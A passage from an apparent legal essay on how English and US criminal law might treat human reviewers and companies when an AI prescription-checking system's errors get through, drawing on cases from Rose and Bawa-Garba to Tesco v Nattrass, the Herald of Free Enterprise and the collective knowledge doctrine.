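The prosecutor would do better with evidence of how often the system makes deadly mistakes. If 0.2% of the system's outputs contain harmful errors, as in the earlier illustration, and one in a hundred of those errors would be fatal, someone who approves a single prescription without reading it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of letting a fatal error through. A court is unlikely to call that an obvious risk of death. But someone who does this for a year at the pharmacy's pace would approve about four fatal errors. The result could depend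 on whether the prosecution may treat the whole year of unread approvals as the breach, or only the approval that led to the patient's death. Rose concerned a single appointment and does not settle the point.

Warnings would make a bigger difference. If the pharmacy had told the reviewer that the system overlooks blood thinners in the notes, or if the screen had marked this prescription as doubtful, the reviewer would have had the kind of alert that Vincent's optometrist, Rose, lacked. Managers who share what they know about a system's failures therefore help the reviewer catch errors, but they also make the reviewer easier to convict if one gets through. If they keep quiet, the reviewer may have Rose's defence, but the managers would not, at least on this point, because they saw the errors in the trials.

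The warning also has to reach the person accused. In 2019 the Court of Appeal followed Rose and quashed the conviction of Mohammed Kuddus, who ran a takeaway. A customer who had mentioned her allergies when ordering through a website died after eating the meal, but there was no evidence that anyone had passed her message on to Kuddus. Similarly, a warning that stays in an AI vendor's documentation might do little to prove that a reviewer could have foreseen a failure.

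Many review tools, unlike the software in Rose's shop, can record which tabs a person opened. A record that the reviewer never opened a tab is good evidence of a breach, but under Rose it can also help the defence by proving that the reviewer lacked the information that would have made the danger obvious.

American courts do not have to follow Rose. The Model Penal Code refers to the circumstances known to the defendant, which supports a similar defence, but it also refers to the "nature and purpose" of the defendant's conduct. Since the purpose of reviewing is to find errors, a prosecutor could argue that a reviewer should be aware of them.

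### A doctor on a double shift

On 18 February 2011, Hadiza Bawa-Garba was the most senior junior doctor on duty in the children's assessment unit at Leicester Royal Infirmary. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave. Jack Adcock, aged six, arrived at about 10.15 am, limp and unresponsive. He was in septic shock from pneumonia, but Bawa-Garba first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration. He died that evening.

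The Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018) describes the conditions Bawa-Garba relied on in her defence. Because of a computer failure, the results of blood tests she had ordered at about 10.45 did not reach her until about 4.15. She had no senior house officer to help her, the unit was using more agency nurses, and one nurse switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her. She worked 12 or 13 hours without a break.

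The prosecution concentrated on what she could have done despite all this. She did not look at a noon chest X-ray until about three o'clock, and she never asked a consultant for help with Jack. When the senior consultant arrived at 4.30, she told him about the pneumonia and one abnormal result but said that Jack was much better. According to the High Court's judgment in *GMC v Bawa-Garba* (2018), the prosecution's own expert thought her first diagnosis became negligent only once the initial blood tests gave clear evidence of shock.

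In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and a nurse, Isabel Amaro, and acquitted the ward sister. The trial judge had told the jurors to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault, because their task was not to rank everyone who might have contributed to the death. The prosecution and the defence had also agreed not to show the jury the hospital's own investigation. The Court of Appeal later said the hospital's failings had only ever been of "peripheral relevance" to Bawa-Garba's guilt.

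This ruling is compatible with Adomako, where Lord Mackay told juries to consider all the circumstances, if a bad working condition bears on guilt only through its effect on what the defendant could know and do. A computer failure is relevant because it helps explain why a doctor had not read a result by noon, but whether managers should have bought a better computer concerns the managers' fault. Similarly, the pharmacy reviewer's quota is relevant to guilt because it limits how long anyone could spend on a prescription, but the managers' reasons for setting it are not.

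In practice, this line may be harder to draw for an AI system. Suppose the pharmacy planted errors in the queue and found that careful reviewers missed half of those in the notes. This finding is evidence that the managers were at fault, since they kept the screen anyway, but it is also some of the best evidence of what a competent reviewer could have achieved. A defence lawyer who agreed to keep it from the jury would seriously weaken the reviewer's case.

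Judges have more freedom in sentencing. The trial judge took into account that the unit was busy and could not limit its intake, that nobody had neglected Jack through laziness or selfishness, and that Bawa-Garba shared responsibility with others. He gave her a suspended two-year prison term, which the Court of Appeal called "a conspicuously light sentence".

The same conditions came up again when the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, wanted to strike her off. A tribunal had suspended her for a year instead, citing staff shortages and computer failures among other things. Her lawyer argued that when other safeguards are working, an equally bad mistake does no harm and may never lead to proceedings, which almost any overseer could argue. In the judgment published by the National Archives, Mr Justice Ouseley saw some force in this but thought that the missing safeguards did not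 make her any less culpable, and the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2018. It held that culpability varies even within gross negligence, so the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings without contradicting the jury.

### Four kinds of lapse

In *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako* (1993), an earlier stage of the Adomako litigation, the Court of Appeal gave examples of states of mind that could justify a finding of gross negligence. They included indifference to an obvious risk, a decision to run a known risk, and inattention to an important matter, going beyond "mere inadvertence". These examples help distinguish lapses that look the same in a record of approved prescriptions.

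A reviewer who reads everything carefully but fails to recognise one dangerous combination is very unlikely to be guilty in either system. If competent reviewers miss three errors in ten, a single miss may not even breach the duty of care. But honest effort is not in itself a defence. Bawa-Garba was trying to help Jack, and the jury convicted her because she missed clear signs over many hours. A reviewer who approved the painkiller despite a full-screen warning would be at more risk, even if the mistake was honest.

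An impossible workload bears on whether a reviewer is guilty. A reviewer who has 32 seconds cannot read every note, so leaving one unopened is not exceptionally bad and may be what a reasonable person would do. The defence is weaker if something about the case demanded more time. Ouseley thought that Bawa-Garba should have sought assistance, and a prosecutor could ask why a reviewer who saw a danger sign did not hold the prescription back. A reviewer who has complained about the quota in writing is in a better position than one who has silently kept up with it. Fear of dismissal may be an understandable reason for silence, but it would probably affect the sentence more than the verdict.

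Approving a prescription without reading it is more serious when the reviewer had time to read it. That fits the description of indifference, and an American prosecutor could try to prove recklessness. In England, Rose may prevent a conviction for a single prescription that carried no warning, however lazy the reviewer was. The prosecution's chances improve greatly if the screen showed an alert or the dangerous drug was in plain view, because the reviewer had the relevant information and ignored it. A two-second approval in the log does not prove indifference on its own, since a reviewer rushing to meet a quota can leave the same record.

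Deliberate distraction is worst where the danger is continuous. A safety driver who watches a video in a moving car does not need to investigate to know that the car could kill someone, so Rose offers little protection. The pharmacy's reviewer endangers no one by watching football as long as the prescriptions wait. The danger begins when the reviewer approves them without reading, and a reviewer who was watching football will find it harder to blame the workload.

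*Medicine, Mistakes and Manslaughter* (2009), a Cambridge lecture, compares two anaesthetists. One got high on anaesthetic gases before an operation, and the other injected oxygen into the wrong tube in a momentary slip. The English law of gross negligence covers both, but the lecture argues that the law should separate such cases more clearly by requiring at least recklessness for a conviction. That would protect the attentive reviewer completely. It could also protect someone like Adomako, who missed obvious signs for minutes without realising that anything was wrong, so whether the change is desirable depends partly on whether people deserve blame for risks they didn't notice.

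Poor working conditions are a weaker excuse for an overseer who chose to look away. Hours of watching a system that never fails can explain why a bored safety driver picked up a phone, and a judge could reduce the sentence for that reason. But boredom is unlikely to prevent a conviction, because the driver could still have left the phone alone.

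## How does criminal law find an organisation at fault?

Convicting the reviewer would not settle whether the pharmacy had also committed a crime. A company can think and act only through people, so judges and legislators have had to decide whose faults count as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution. American federal courts attribute the faults of nearly every employee to the company. English courts long did so only for a few people at the top, until Parliament extended the rule to more people. For deaths, Parliament has also created an offence that does not depend on finding a guilty individual.

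### Any employee's crime

In 1904 the published price for sending sugar by rail from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per hundred pounds. Two traffic managers at the New York Central railroad agreed by letter to refund five cents of it so that a Detroit sugar dealer would not switch to shipping by water. The Elkins Act, a federal law of 1903, made such rebates a crime. A jury convicted the railroad and one of the managers on six counts. The court fined the manager $6,000 in total and the railroad $108,000.

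US federal law can hold a company criminally liable for its employees' acts under a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court applied the rule in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), where a railroad had been fined over illegal rebates. The railroad argued that its board had never authorised a crime, so the fine punished innocent shareholders. Justice Day rejected this. Employers were already liable for their employees' civil wrongs, even those committed against orders, and he thought criminal liability went "only a step farther". He also reasoned that Congress could not stop rebates by punishing individuals while the railroads kept the benefit.

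Both traffic managers had authority to set prices, so the case did not settle whether a company is guilty when a junior employee breaks the law. Later federal courts extended the rule to junior staff who act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not contribute to an association that promoted the city for conventions. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though his managers had told him not to make such threats and he said he had acted out of personal pique.

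The pharmacy's reviewer approves prescriptions as part of the job, and approvals bring in money, so a prosecutor could easily prove that the reviewer acted within the scope of employment and to benefit the pharmacy. Finding a crime would be harder, because respondeat superior holds a company liable for an offence that an employee has committed, and a reviewer who merely made a mistake under pressure has not committed one. The prosecutor could instead try to prove that a manager recklessly endangered patients.

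The federal rule might not apply to the pharmacy, because most killings and injuries fall under state law. The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for such crimes. It requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. In a state with that rule, a reviewer's crime would not be enough by itself to convict the pharmacy. But if managers knew that reviewers were approving prescriptions without reading them, and let it continue, they might have recklessly tolerated the offence.

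Under the federal rule, it hardly matters how well a company designed the overseers' job. Even a company that gives its overseers plenty of time and good tools can be guilty because one of them broke the law. If no employee committed a crime, the company is innocent, even if its overseers never had a chance of catching the error.

### The few people who count as the company

The leading English case is about an employee who signed off a check he had not made. On 26 September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d, a shilling below the normal price. The evening before, an assistant had found that the reduced packs were gone and had filled the shelf with ordinary ones. She did not tell the store manager, Mr Clement, who was responsible for checking the special offers. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained.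 That morning's entry in the store's record book read "All special offers O.K.", but Clement had not checked the washing powder. After an inspector called, someone added the same entry for earlier days that week.

Advertising a false price was a crime even without a guilty state of mind, but a trader could escape conviction by proving that the offence was another person's fault and that the trader had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed Clement, the store manager. The magistrates fined the company £25, but it appealed up to the House of Lords and won in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971).

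Lord Reid explained that a corporation, unlike a living person, has no mind or hands, so somebody has to act as the company. The directors, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers do this. Their subordinates do not, even if they have some discretion, because they carry out orders. The board can also have someone else act as the company by giving them full power over part of the business, but Tesco's board had not done this for Clement. He answered, through a branch inspector and an area controller, to a regional director. He was therefore "another person", whom Tesco could blame. Lawyers call this rule the identification doctrine, because it identifies the company with the few people who control it.

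The prosecutor in Northwich argued that Tesco could not reasonably expect its manager to follow every instruction and check every shelf each morning, because the store sold thousands of different lines. The same point applies to many oversight roles. The magistrates nevertheless found that the company's training and supervision were adequate, but Lord Reid warned that "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not be due diligence. For an offence with this kind of defence, a company should therefore not escape liability by pointing to instructions that its reviewers have no time to follow.

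According to Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister saw no need to change the law. Lord Reid answered the charge of unfairness by saying that Clement could be prosecuted, just like a small shopkeeper who had made the same mistake. That is little comfort to an overseer, because it gives the company a reason to blame whoever was on duty. In an American federal court, by contrast, proving the reviewer's guilt would help to convict the company.

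The pharmacy's reviewer is far too junior to count as the company. The managers who set the quota and chose the screen might also be too junior if they take orders from directors. The prosecution would have its best chance if a director had read the trial results and personally approved the launch.

The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) pointed out that the doctrine favours large organisations. The more widely a company spreads its decisions, the harder it is to find one person at the top who made the fatal decision. Critics warned that managers could exploit this by handing safety work to semi-independent branches or outside laboratories. By 1996, English prosecutors had only ever charged four companies with manslaughter. The only one convicted, OLL Ltd, was a one-man business, so its managing director's guilt automatically established the company's.

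### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close them, was asleep in his cabin. Water poured in and the ship capsized within minutes. The official death toll is 193, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987).

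A public inquiry led by Mr Justice Sheen found that the assistant bosun's sleep was only the last of many failures. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were shut, but company procedures also required him to be on the bridge before departure. He left the car deck believing that he had seen the assistant bosun on his way to shut them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light. Under the ship's standing orders, he could assume that everything was ready unless someone reported a problem, so he would hear nothing whether the assistant bosun had shut the doors or was still asleep.

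The company had reason to expect this lapse. In 1983 an assistant bosun on a sister ship had also fallen asleep, and that ship had sailed from Dover with its doors open. Two years later one of its captains asked for indicator lights on the bridge. One manager commented, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Sheen also found that no single person was responsible for safety. He concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

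An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and in 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven people with manslaughter. The seven included the captain, the chief officer, the assistant bosun and former senior officials. Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could commit manslaughter, rejecting the older view that only a human being could. But in October 1990, after 27 days of trial, he told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

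The case against P&O failed mainly because of the identification doctrine, under which the jury could convict the company only if it found that someone who embodied the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. Turner also refused to add together the lesser faults of several people. Sheen had condemned a failure spread across the whole management, but under the doctrine a failure of that kind could not make the company guilty.

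The prosecution also lacked evidence against the individuals. At that time it had to prove that each had been reckless about an obvious and serious risk, meaning one that a reasonably prudent person in the same line of work would have noticed. Ships' masters who had worked for P&O testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions, but they did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous. Turner said the risk was "not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

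The Law Commission noticed that the masters' evidence could have been used against the company, since it suggested that nobody there had considered the risk. But the same evidence favoured individual defendants, because when a whole trade shares a bad practice, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that any one person should have seen the danger. The captain's lawyer said his client had relied on procedures that had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. If every online pharmacy gave its reviewers half a minute per prescription, managers could argue much the same. The managers in the invented case would have a weaker defence because they had already seen their own system make the kind of error that proved fatal.

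The Law Commission thought that Turner would probably have reached the same result under the gross negligence test, which the House of Lords restored in Adomako. Personnel Today reported that in 2000 the Court of Appeal held that, even under this test, a company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless a human being identified with it was guilty too. The case arose from the 1997 Southall rail crash, in which seven people died after a driver missed warning signals while the train's automatic warning system was out of action.

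### One guilty senior manager

Parliament first loosened the identification doctrine for economic crime. From 2023, a company could be guilty of an offence such as fraud or false accounting if a senior manager had committed it, even if that manager was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". The government then extended this test to every criminal offence, as the law firm CMS describes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the change passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment.

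Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation also commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority". A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. The section covers partnerships as well as companies and applies throughout the United Kingdom.

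Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence on decisions rather than their job title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). The firm adds that a company can be liable even when it was the victim of the manager's crime. Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence. Tesco's manuals and inspectors would therefore not have protected it if a senior manager had committed the offence. Clement probably would not have counted as a senior manager, since he ran one store out of several hundred, but the regional director might have.

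At the online pharmacy, the person in charge of prescription checking would very likely count as a senior manager, because checking prescriptions is a substantial part of what the business does. Someone with the same job at a supermarket chain with a few pharmacy counters would be less likely to count as one.

The prosecution would still have to prove that this manager committed an offence. Since the patient survived, carelessness would not be enough. The closest charge might be recklessly inflicting grievous bodily harm, under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which requires that the manager foresaw that someone might be hurt. Prosecutors normally bring that charge for violence, so using it against someone who had set a quota would be new. If the manager had read the trial report and written "the reviewer will miss some of these", prosecutors could use that note as evidence of foresight.

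If the patient had died, a manager who knew about the errors could face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter. It is less clear whether the manager's conviction would make the pharmacy guilty of the same offence. Parliament abolished that offence for companies when it created corporate manslaughter in 2007, but section 250 makes no exception for manslaughter. A court may have to decide which provision prevails.

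Section 250 does much less when several people together design a job badly. Suppose the operations manager sets the pace without having seen the trial results. The product manager puts the notes behind a tab, assuming that reviewers have several minutes for each prescription. A third manager sees the blood-thinner errors and reports them on page 40 of a document that nobody reads to the end. Each may have been careless, but unless one of them has committed a crime, section 250 does not make the company guilty of one.

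The Herald prosecution would have failed for the same reason even under section 250. The section would have enlarged the group of people whose guilt could count as P&O's, but Turner found too little evidence to convict any of the senior defendants.

### Fault in how the organisation is run

In 1996 the Law Commission proposed an offence of corporate killing that would not require a guilty individual. Parliament passed a version of it in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under section 1, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a person's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed that person. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances. The way senior management ran its activities must also be a substantial element in the breach.

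Section 250 defines a senior manager in nearly the same way as the 2007 Act, but the two laws use the definition differently. Under the 2007 Act, no senior manager has to be guilty of an offence. Jurors can consider the combined effect of the managers' decisions. They can also consider attitudes, policies and accepted practices that encouraged people to break safety law or tolerate breaches of it. The comment about already paying someone to shut the doors would be useful evidence of such an attitude.

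If the pharmacy's patient had died, this would be the prosecution's best way to convict the company. The pharmacy owes a duty of care to the people it supplies, and the quota, the separate tab and the silence about the trial results are part of how it organises its work. Bad management need only be one cause of the death, so the reviewer's carelessness would not automatically clear the company. The prosecution could ask what precautions a sensible pharmacy would have taken, such as testing reviewers with planted errors or moving the notes to the main screen, and what they would have cost.

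The pharmacy would have two main defences. It could say that directors had no real part in the bad decisions, for instance because a junior designer had chosen the screen. That would be harder to argue about a quota that governs the whole business. It could also say that its conduct was poor but not far below what could be expected, especially if its competitors did the same. The reviewer's catch rate would be relevant to this second defence, as would the cost of raising it.

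Experience suggests that large organisations are still hard to convict. The first company found guilty under the Act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees. A geologist had died when a trench collapsed on him, and the court fined the company £385,000. Its only director ran everything, so the case did not really test the new approach.

Frances Cappuccini died in 2012 after an emergency caesarean at a hospital run by the Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust. Prosecutors charged the trust with corporate manslaughter, alleging that it had failed to make sure its anaesthetists were properly qualified and supervised, and charged one of the anaesthetists, Errol Cornish, with gross negligence manslaughter. It was the first corporate manslaughter case against an NHS trust (Dyer, 2016, *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses*). On 28 January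 2016, the judge ruled that neither defendant had a case to answer and told the jury to acquit both (Longfield and Moore, 2016, *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies*). Prosecutors no longer had to prove an individual guilty to convict the trust, but they still needed evidence of a gross breach.

The Act gives public bodies an additional protection by excluding duties of care that relate to decisions about public policy, including how to allocate public money. A public hospital with too few reviewers might argue that its staffing resulted from such a decision, but a private pharmacy could not.

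The Act covers only deaths, so the pharmacy whose patient survived cannot be guilty under it. The most direct charge would be under an older law, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 3 requires employers to protect the public from risks arising from their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. Exposing people to such a risk is an offence even if nobody is hurt. The prosecution does not have to identify a guilty manager, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

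Prosecutors used the 1974 Act against British Rail after the Clapham rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people. The inquiry had found that the errors went "much wider and higher in the organisation" than the people working that day. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation still thought such charges inadequate after a disaster. A conviction for breaking safety rules carries less condemnation than one for manslaughter, even when both end in a fine.

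### Managers who had the power to prevent it

Another American doctrine makes individual managers guilty because of the position they held. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about both. His staff told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. The inspectors returned in 1972 and found that rodents were still getting at the food. Acme pleaded guilty to breaking the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him, and he was fined $250.

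In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rodent-infested warehouse. The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The Court also considered earlier sanitation problems at the company's Philadelphia warehouse relevant, because they had put him on notice that he could not rely on his subordinates to keep the warehouses clean.

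The pharmacy's managers had similar notice from the trials. If the responsible corporate officer doctrine applied to them, they could hardly defend themselves by saying that checking prescriptions was somebody else's job.

But the doctrine probably does not apply. American courts have used it mainly for food, drug and environmental laws that protect the public and do not require a guilty state of mind. It does not make a manager guilty of an ordinary homicide or assault, and selling a drug that a doctor has properly prescribed does not obviously break the food and drug law, even if the drug is dangerous for that patient. The software firm's executives might be more exposed if their product counted as a medical device and they had sold it in breach of the device rules.

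Sentences are usually light, since a first offence of this kind under the food and drug law carries at most a year in prison. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, two executives whose company's eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers and said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. One of the judges who upheld the sentences thought the DeCosters had been negligent, so the case does not show that a court would imprison a manager who had done everything reasonable.

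The table compares the routes. In its last column, "alone" means that no employee or manager has committed a crime of their own.

| Route | Whose fault the prosecution must prove | Is a badly designed oversight role alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (US federal law) | Any employee who commits a crime within the job and partly for the company's benefit | No |
| Identification doctrine (English common law) | A director or other person who counts as the company | No |
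| Senior manager test (section 250, UK) | A senior manager who commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority | No |
| Corporate manslaughter (2007 Act, UK) | The organisation, with senior management's conduct a substantial element in a gross breach | Yes, if it causes a death and falls far below what can reasonably be expected |
| Health and safety offence (1974 Act, Great Britain) | The employer, for exposing the public to a risk | Yes, unless the employer proves that it did all that was reasonably practicable |
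| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | A manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and did not | No; the role must also lead to a violation of a law that the doctrine covers, and it is the manager who is convicted |

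## Can knowledge and fault spread across employees be added together?

Most of these routes to convicting a company depend on finding one guilty person. That can be impossible when several employees each know part of the story and never compare notes. Suppose the online pharmacy had different staff, and four of them each knew one important fact:

- The engineer knows that the AI system gets 0.2% of prescriptions dangerously wrong, but assumes that plenty of people are checking them.
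- The operations manager knows that the pharmacy has cut its reviewers from six to two, but thinks the system hardly ever makes a mistake.
- One of the reviewers knows that nobody can properly read 900 prescriptions in a day, but believes that a pharmacist checks them all again later.
- The compliance officer has promised a government health programme, which pays for many of the drugs, that a person reads every prescription in full. The promise was true when there were six reviewers.

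Each day, the two remaining reviewers handle 1,800 prescriptions between them, so they receive about 3.6 dangerous ones (1,800 × 0.002). Nobody at the pharmacy has worked this out, because nobody has all the figures. One of the dangerous prescriptions gets through, and the patient dies.

A prosecutor might accuse the pharmacy of knowingly lying to the government about its checks, or of causing the death through gross negligence. But each of the four employees has a fairly innocent explanation, so the prosecutor would want to add together what they knew, what they intended or how carelessly they behaved. Courts are more willing to add up knowledge than intent, and some countries have passed laws that let courts add up careless conduct.

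### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The leading American case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (Judge Bownes, 1987), concerns a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, and wilful failure to do so was a crime. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time he gave a single teller two to four cheques, all for less than $10,000, and received one lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury began investigating.

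A jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew within the scope of the job, and also the sum of what all its employees knew. Under the second rule, if Employee A knew one part of the reporting rules, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". Lawyers call this second rule the collective knowledge doctrine.

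A conviction required the failure to report to be wilful, as well as knowledge of the rules. The judge said the jurors could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether the bank had been indifferent, they could consider how it informed employees of the law, whether it checked that employees obeyed and how it responded to warnings.

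On appeal, the bank objected that these instructions let the jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not know a fact if one part of the company has half of it and another part has the other half. Bownes disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide their work into small pieces, so a company's knowledge is the sum of what its parts know. He considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank organised like this one.

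It is doubtful that the bank's conviction depended on adding together what different employees knew or intended. A former teller testified that Murphy, one of the head tellers, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". If the jurors believed this, Murphy alone had both the knowledge and the intent, and the bank was guilty through her under the ordinary rule of respondeat superior. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, say the appeal court seems to have relied on that rule. But the testimony concerned one occasion, and there were 31 convictions. Bownes also pointed to evidence of indifference among other employees, including some who suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker avoiding the reporting rules and did not ask whether they should report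 him.

The bank was therefore less like the pharmacy with four uninformed employees than some accounts suggest. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) and *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* (Elliott) describe several tellers who each handled part of the money, but according to the judgment, a single teller handled each withdrawal and saw the whole amount.

### Lorries, nuclear waste and a gas pipeline

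Bownes relied partly on older cases about trucking companies. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), a federal court in Virginia convicted a company of breaking a safety rule about unfit drivers. Its employees collectively knew about the violations, and the company did nothing. The court held that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information and understood what it meant. Other trucking cases involved limits on drivers' hours and the logs they had to keep.

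Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends companies, argue that these cases have little bearing on most corporate crime. The trucking companies had a specific legal duty to act. The courts defined "wilfully" to include plain indifference to the law, which is easier to prove than an intention to break it. The facts also suggested deliberate disregard rather than an honest mistake. An AI deployer might be in a similar position if a regulation required it to provide effective human review and its staff knew it was not doing so.

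The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to add together what different employees knew in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for businesses involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The trial judge told jurors to treat the knowledge of all employees as "one collective pool of information", and they found the company liable.

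The appeal court sent the case back for a new trial on those claims. It said the judge's instruction allowed jurors to find that the company knew its claims were false even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflict, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The False Claims Act covers people who deliberately avoid the truth or recklessly disregard it, but Congress did not mean it to penalise honest mistakes or ordinary negligence.

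The court also answered Bownes's worry about companies that divide up what they know. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, that structure could help prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. So the government could still win against a company that kept its departments apart to avoid knowing, but not against one whose departments had simply failed to share information.

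The D.C. Circuit did not overrule Bownes's decision, which came from a different circuit, but distinguished it as a criminal case in which the necessary intent came from particular employees. Still, it is strange that a company might avoid a civil penalty on facts that would be enough to prove knowledge in a criminal trial.

The doctrine returned to the criminal courts after a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and damaged 108 homes, according to Judge Henderson's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense*. A grand jury charged the pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), with obstructing the accident investigation and with 27 violations of pipeline safety law. The alleged violations included failing to pressure-test lines, keeping poor records and relying on wrong or incomplete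 information, according to Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*.

In the United States, a grand jury decides whether to bring serious federal charges, and a separate jury decides guilt. The prosecutor told the PG&E grand jury that the company could wilfully break the law through the actions of all its employees, even if none of them was individually guilty. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined employees' intent in this way. Henderson refused, saying that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information, and that employees' knowledge of a duty and their disregard of it could together show that the company acted wilfully. But he was applying a lenient test, under which an error before the grand jury matters only if it harmed the defendant.

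The judge was stricter at the trial, where jurors could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In August 2016 they convicted the company of five of the pipeline charges and of obstruction.

Some lawyers took the verdict as support for collective knowledge, as the title of Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) suggests. Solow, a defence lawyer and former federal prosecutor, went further and said the conviction rested on collective intent. He reported that the jury could add up employees' knowledge and infer wilfulness from the company's legal duty. Nyquist and colleagues are more reliable on wilfulness because they cite the final jury instruction on it. The case therefore supports adding up what employees knew, but not convicting a company of a wilful crime when nobody in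 it was wilful.

### What courts will add up

Knowledge is the easiest to add up across employees, but commentators disagree about how many American courts allow it. Elliott says most federal circuits have adopted this doctrine, while Diamantis says most are unfriendly to it. Both agree that courts seldom use it. Massachusetts state courts add up employees' knowledge where a crime requires only knowledge, and in 2022 one of them relied on this to let a labour-trafficking charge proceed against a company.

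Courts have generally refused to add together the intent of different employees. In a 1990 case against LBS Bank, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees but said that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". The distinction makes sense because facts known to different people can combine into a larger fact, as when the staffing and the workload together make the compliance officer's promise false. But if the operations manager wants to save money and the compliance officer wants to keep a contract, their aims do not add up to an aim to deceive.

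Massachusetts courts also refuse to combine employees' knowledge to prove that a company was reckless. This matters for AI oversight because recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, is often the most serious accusation a company could realistically face. An engineer, a manager and a reviewer may each know something that makes the risk worse, while none of them knows how large it is.

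Adding up negligence raises a different problem from adding up knowledge, because negligence does not require awareness. Several people may each be a little careless and together cause terrible harm. The D.C. Circuit has said that a company can be liable for its employees' negligent acts, but that a court cannot combine those acts to create a wrongful corporate intent. Combining them to prove that the company was grossly negligent is easier to justify. The judge in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* trial refused to do even that, and Parliament had to pass an Act to change the law in the United Kingdom.

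### How much should count as known?

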